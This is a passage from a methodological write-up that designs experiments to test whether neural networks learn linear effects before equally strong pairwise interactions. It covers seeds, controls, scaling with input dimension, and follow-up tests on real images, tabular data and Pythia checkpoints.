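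The median training time is a better summary than the mean. Barak and colleagues found that a few runs took far longer than the rest, and some did not finish within 100,000 steps. A single unfinished run makes the mean undefined, but the median can still be calculated if more than half of the runs finish. Wider networks had fewer very slow runs, although learning did not speed up in proportion to width.

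Suppose R typically varies by a factor of about 1.4 between sets of initial weights. Fifty runs then estimate the median to within about 13%, which is just enough to distinguish a median of 1.7 from the threshold of 1.5. A pilot study can measure the actual variation, but its runs should not count towards the final result.

The initial weights caused most of the variation in those parity runs, so two conditions being compared should start from the same weights.

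The experimenter should also report how often each order occurred, because the median doesn't show whether runs differed in which effect they learned first. If R is 4 in 60% of runs and 0.5 in the others, the median is 4, even though 40% of the networks learned the interaction first. Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging over random seeds treats the differences between them as noise, and that researchers should make that choice deliberately.

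### Slow in itself, or held back?

If R is large, the interaction may be slow to learn even on its own, or learning the linear effect may delay it. Training one network to fit x₁ alone and another to fit x₂x₃ alone can distinguish these explanations. If the ratio of their half-times equals R, the interaction is slow to learn even on its own. If both networks learn equally fast, learning the terms together delays the interaction.

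In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) made a similar comparison for features that compete. One parity rule always gave the label, and a second, computed from other inputs, matched the label on a chosen fraction of examples. They counted the epochs until the network's predictions reached a correlation of 0.95 with the first rule, using 30 runs for each parity setting. Their baseline was data in which the second rule was unrelated to the label.

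A simpler second rule delayed the network's learning of the first, and even a second rule of nearly the same complexity caused some delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a certain point, but beyond it the delay grew sharply. Even when the rules agreed on 99% of examples, the network eventually learned the first rule perfectly.

In the matched experiment, the two terms are independent and fitting the target requires both, so this kind of competition shouldn't occur. But removing x₁ from the target also makes the labels less variable, which reduces the noise in the gradient. To check this, the experimenter can train a third network on x₂x₃ plus a random ±1 independent of the inputs. If that network learns the interaction as slowly as the one trained on the full target, the extra variation is enough to explain the delay.

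Two more targets test the measurement itself. With x₁ + x₄, R should be close to 1, and any consistent departure from 1 suggests an error in the procedure. With x₂x₃ + x₄x₅, the median R should also be close to 1, and the spread of R shows how far chance alone can separate two equally difficult interactions.

### Coding, strength and the number of inputs

The next step is to replace one irrelevant input with the product x₂x₃. The target is then linear in the network's inputs, so the network no longer has to compute the product. If R falls to about 1, the delay came from computing the product. If R stays high, something else is keeping it high, perhaps the labels or the measurement.

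Varying the coefficients tests whether effect size explains the order of learning. The target becomes b·x₁ + c·x₂x₃, with c/b ranging from ¼ to 4 and b² + c² = 2 to keep the total variance constant. With a fixed kernel, R does not depend on c/b. If only effect size matters, R is 1 when the coefficients are equal, and the larger term is always learned first. A network that learns its features may have R above 1 (linear term first) at equal coefficients and below 1 (interaction first) once the interaction is strong enough.

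The ratio c/b at which the order reverses is worth reporting. If the interaction has to be ten times as strong as the linear effect to be learned first, the network has a strong bias towards linear effects. If it only has to be a third stronger, as in the earlier calculation for ReLU units, modest differences in effect size can decide the order in real data.

A linear effect of one input also involves fewer inputs than a pairwise interaction. To remove this difference, one can replace x₁ with (x₁ + x₄)/√2, which has the same variance but depends on two inputs. If R falls to 1, the linear term's advantage came from having fewer inputs rather than from being linear. The linear effect can also be spread over 4 or 16 inputs. With the fixed kernel from the earlier example, this does not change the learning speed, because every weighted sum of inputs has the same eigenvalue. Adam adjusts each weight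 separately, so it might learn a spread-out effect at a different speed.

### Holding the features fixed

Freezing the hidden layer and training only the output weights shows how much of the gap would exist without feature learning. This works only if the frozen layer is wide enough. With 512 inputs there are 130,816 pairs of inputs, but the output weights of 1,000 frozen units can fit at most 1,000 independent functions. On average, such a network could recover less than 1% of a pair's interaction, however long it trained.

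Alternatively, we can train all the weights but make them move very little. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, explains that rescaling a wide network's output can produce anything from nearly fixed features to strong feature learning. If we multiply the output by a large number and lower the learning rate to match, tiny changes in the weights can fit the data. A network with 512 inputs and 1,000 hidden units then has about 514,000 nearly fixed features, one for each weight.

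Karkada and colleagues used this method to move between training times proportional to 1/λ and 1/√λ, where λ is the kernel eigenvalue. When they increased feature learning further, the exponent of 1/λ fell from 0.5 to about 0.4, though they suspect the 0.4 depends on other settings.

They also checked directly whether the features had changed. For every pair of inputs, they multiplied the two inputs' weights in each hidden unit and added the products across units. These sums stay constant if the features are fixed. In their feature-learning networks, the sums grew for the inputs the target used.

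### Changing the training recipe

A result from one optimizer and one activation function applies only to that combination. A reasonable set of variations is two optimizers (SGD and Adam), two learning rates, three output scales, two widths and two activations, which gives 48 combinations. Testing all of them is better than changing one setting at a time, because the effect of one setting can depend on another. For example, Adam should reduce the gap more when the gradient has little noise.

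With five values of d, three targets and 50 sets of initial weights, each combination takes 750 runs, and all the combinations together take 36,000. This is fewer than the more than 50,000 runs Paren used to study parity rules. The results of Karkada and colleagues suggest where the number of runs could be reduced. In their experiments, changing the width, depth, learning rate or batch size did not noticeably affect the exponent of 0.5, but changing the output scale did.

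Muon, which Dragutinović and colleagues compared with gradient descent, would be a useful third optimizer. If a gap disappears with Muon, the way SGD treats strong and weak directions probably caused it.

The learning rate needs the most care. Abbe and colleagues used a rate of 0.4/d, where d is the number of inputs, in their simulation with 100 inputs. If the rate stays constant as d grows, noise builds up in more irrelevant weights and may delay the interaction more than the linear effect. Barak and colleagues found a possible sign of this when they used a constant learning rate. Learning time first grew as a power of d, but the exponent increased when d was large.

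One can check for this problem by halving the learning rate, which should double both half-times. If it doesn't, the rate is too high for that value of d. This check also deals with Paren's reason for avoiding SGD, that its sensitivity to the learning rate would make a failure to learn hard to interpret.

Each network must also be able to learn both terms. A network without biases may be unable to represent one of them, as the earlier examples of even and odd activations showed. The experimenter should use the single-term runs to find and exclude any network that cannot learn one of the terms.

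The last variation is to reuse examples. Training sets of 10d and d² examples are useful because there are about d²/2 pairs, so when d is large, the smaller set has far fewer examples than there are pairs. Increasing the number of steps in proportion to the dataset size, as Paren did, separates the effect of repetition from the effect of more varied data.

### The decisive variation: the number of inputs

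Adding irrelevant inputs is the most informative variation, because the theories predict very different results for it. It doesn't change the target, the variance of each term or the frequency of its values, so none of these can explain a change in R.

| Explanation | d = 32 | d = 64 | d = 128 | d = 256 | d = 512 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel, d/2 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 1 |
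| Time proportional to 1/√λ | 4 | 5.7 | 8 | 11.3 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Leap heuristic, ½ ln d | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 | about 0.2 |
| Effect size or frequency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The fixed-kernel row uses the example kernel with eigenvalues 1/d and 2/d². The second row uses the same eigenvalues but applies the rule that Karkada and colleagues measured. That rule might not hold when one network learns two terms together.

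The last column gives the slope of R against d when both axes are logarithmic. This slope is more reliable than any single value of R, because the theories leave out constants that depend on the activation and the initialization. For instance, the leap heuristic could be wrong by a factor of two at every d and still predict slow growth. If the median R is accurate to about 13% at each of the five values of d, the slope is accurate to about 0.06, which is enough to distinguish all four predictions.

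The second version of the frequency explanation counts particular settings of the relevant inputs. Each setting of x₂ and x₃ is half as common as each value of x₁, which could make R about 2, but R still wouldn't change with d.

Theory for deeper networks also predicts a gap that grows with the number of inputs, d. *Early learning in large residual networks* (2026) analyses very wide networks in which each layer adds to the output of the previous one. If the activation function is zero at zero, the network first learns the linear part of the target, and higher-degree terms are smaller by increasing powers of d. For any finite d, the network still learns a nonlinear function, but inefficiently when d is large.

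Published experiments cover parts of this test. Barak and colleagues measured how long networks took to learn parity rules with two to eight relevant inputs, out of 10 to 40 total inputs, but did not include a linear effect for comparison. Karkada and colleagues compared polynomials of different degrees, mainly with 200 inputs, but never combined two in the same target. Abbe and colleagues trained one network on several terms, but used only one value of d and included no pairwise interaction.

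The experimenter has to train the network long enough to test the longest predicted delay. If a network with 512 inputs recovers half of x₁ after 500 steps, a fixed kernel would need 128,000 steps for the interaction. A run that stopped after 10,000 steps could show only that R is greater than 20. The limit in step 4 of the procedure allows twice the delay that the fixed kernel predicts.

### What each result would refute

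| Result | What it would refute |
|---|---|
| R is below 1.5 at every d, with every training recipe | A general tendency to learn linear effects clearly before equally strong interactions |
| R is above 1.5 with some recipes and below it with others | The claim as a rule for all networks |
| R is about 1 at equal coefficients, and the larger term always comes first | A bias towards linear effects as such |
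| R is above 1.5 but doesn't change with d | The fixed-kernel and 1/√λ predictions, and the explanation based on effect size |
| The slope is about 0.2 | The same explanations, and both versions of the frequency explanation |
| The slope is about 0.5 | The fixed-kernel prediction and the prediction of logarithmic growth |
| The slope is about 1 | The prediction of logarithmic growth and the 1/√λ prediction |
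| R is large, but each term alone takes equally long | The idea that interactions are slow in themselves |
| R stays large when the product is an input | The idea that the delay comes from computing the product |

Each theory holds only under its assumptions. A slope of 0.2 would show that fixed features don't explain the learning order in that network, but it wouldn't disprove the mathematics of fixed kernels. Likewise, a slope of 0.5 might mean that the initial weights were too small for the leap heuristic to apply. The runs with different output scales would help check this.

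### Synthetic labels on real inputs

The first step towards real data is to use real images with an artificial target. Karkada and colleagues did this with CIFAR-5m, which contains millions of images similar to those in CIFAR-10. They calculated the images' principal components, scaled each to variance 1, and used polynomials of these components as labels. Networks learned the polynomials in the order that the kernel eigenvalues predicted.

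The matched test would use the label z₁ + z₂z₃, where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are components that carry nearly equal shares of the images' total variance. If each share is γ, the example kernel predicts R = 1/(2γ), which is 50 for shares of 1% and 500 for shares of 0.1%. The 1/√λ rule predicts about 7 and 22. Choosing components with less variance changes these predictions in the same way as adding irrelevant inputs, so the experimenter can repeat the scaling test without changing the images.

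Principal components are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, so z₂z₃ can still correlate with other terms. Karkada and colleagues found that simple averages then overestimate the coefficients, because they count the same part of the target in more than one term. They corrected this by going through the polynomials from low to high degree and removing from each one whatever the earlier ones could explain. In a test of learning order, that correction would attribute any overlap between the linear effect and the interaction to the linear effect, so estimating both coefficients in one regression is safer.

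The result would also concern interactions between principal components, which may not correspond to interactions between pixels.

### Tabular data with a fitted additive model

Tables have named inputs, such as age or time of day, so an interaction between two of them is easier to interpret, but the true components are unknown. One solution is to fit an additive model with main effects and pairwise interactions and use its predictions as the labels. Park and colleagues' network is suitable because it learns a separate function for each component and builds interactions from products of functions of single inputs. The experimenter can then take one linear effect and one pairwise interaction from the fitted model, scale them to equal variance, and train new networks on their sum.

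The New York bike-share data that Lengerich and colleagues used is one candidate. Demand follows daily and weekly cycles, so it has real interactions, and their networks predicted it best without dropout. But the effect of time of day is strongly curved, so the fitted model must separate the linear effects from the other main effects.

This design loses whatever the additive model missed. The number of rows is also limited, so the experimenter has to reuse examples in training and set some rows aside to measure recovery. The quantitative predictions become less reliable as well. On a table of mushroom characteristics, the eigenvalue formula of Karkada and colleagues captured the rough trend but not the numbers, so for a table it would be better to calculate the kernel's eigenvalues directly from the rows.

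Training on the original labels brings the test closer to practice, but the additive model's fitted components are then only estimates of the true effects. If that model underestimates an interaction, the network will appear to recover it earlier than it does.

### Real images with matched classifiers

No reliable list of components exists for real images with their original labels. The experimenter can instead use the stricter comparison described earlier, between a linear and a non-linear classifier of equal accuracy. A network with the activation |z| and no biases is a good choice for the non-linear classifier because it can compute only even functions. If one classifier is more accurate, training it on fewer images can make their accuracies equal.

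The test should track the share of the network's success that each classifier explains. A suitable prediction would be that the linear classifier's share is at least 0.1 higher until the network reaches the classifiers' accuracy. If the shares are equal throughout that period, the experiment gives no evidence of a specifically linear phase.

At this stage the experiment can show which classifier a network resembles more, but not how much later the network learns interactions, because it no longer measures recovery, half-times or R. The even network may also correlate with a linear classifier, because real images are not symmetric around their average.

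### Public checkpoints of language models

With large language models, most researchers can only study checkpoints that others have released. The original Pythia models have one training run per size. According to *Pythia* (2023), training 25 versions with different seeds would have cost about $10 million. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later added nine runs for each of five smaller models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, so each of these now has ten runs with 154 checkpoints per run.

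A test on these models could compare the main effects of the previous two words with the interaction between them. The researcher would estimate all three from word counts in the training text, then use a regression at each checkpoint to see how much of each the model had learned.

Such a test can also separate interaction order from frequency. The researcher can choose main effects from rare two-word patterns and interactions from common three-word patterns made of other words, so that both occur equally often. If the models still learn the main effects first, frequency alone cannot explain the order.

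Early in training, the checkpoints are too far apart to detect a small gap between when a main effect appears and when an interaction does. The models were saved at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. In the early range, we can be sure that R is above 1.5 only if the interaction appears at least two checkpoints after the main effect.

The learning rate also rises at the start of training, which distorts the comparison. If it rises in proportion to the step number, the accumulated learning rate grows with the square of the step number. Half-times at steps 100 and 200 then differ by a factor of 2 in steps but by a factor of 4 in accumulated learning rate. R is best reported both in steps and in accumulated learning rate.

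Van der Wal and colleagues found that training was largely consistent across seeds, but two of the ten runs of the largest model were outliers with sudden spikes in the loss. A researcher should decide how to treat such runs before looking at R. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the batches, so a researcher can't tell from these runs which of the two caused a difference.

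Most of the controls can't be run on released checkpoints, because removing a term from the training text, changing the optimizer or adding irrelevant inputs requires training the model again. Without these controls, a large R would show that the released models learned the chosen main effects first, but not why.
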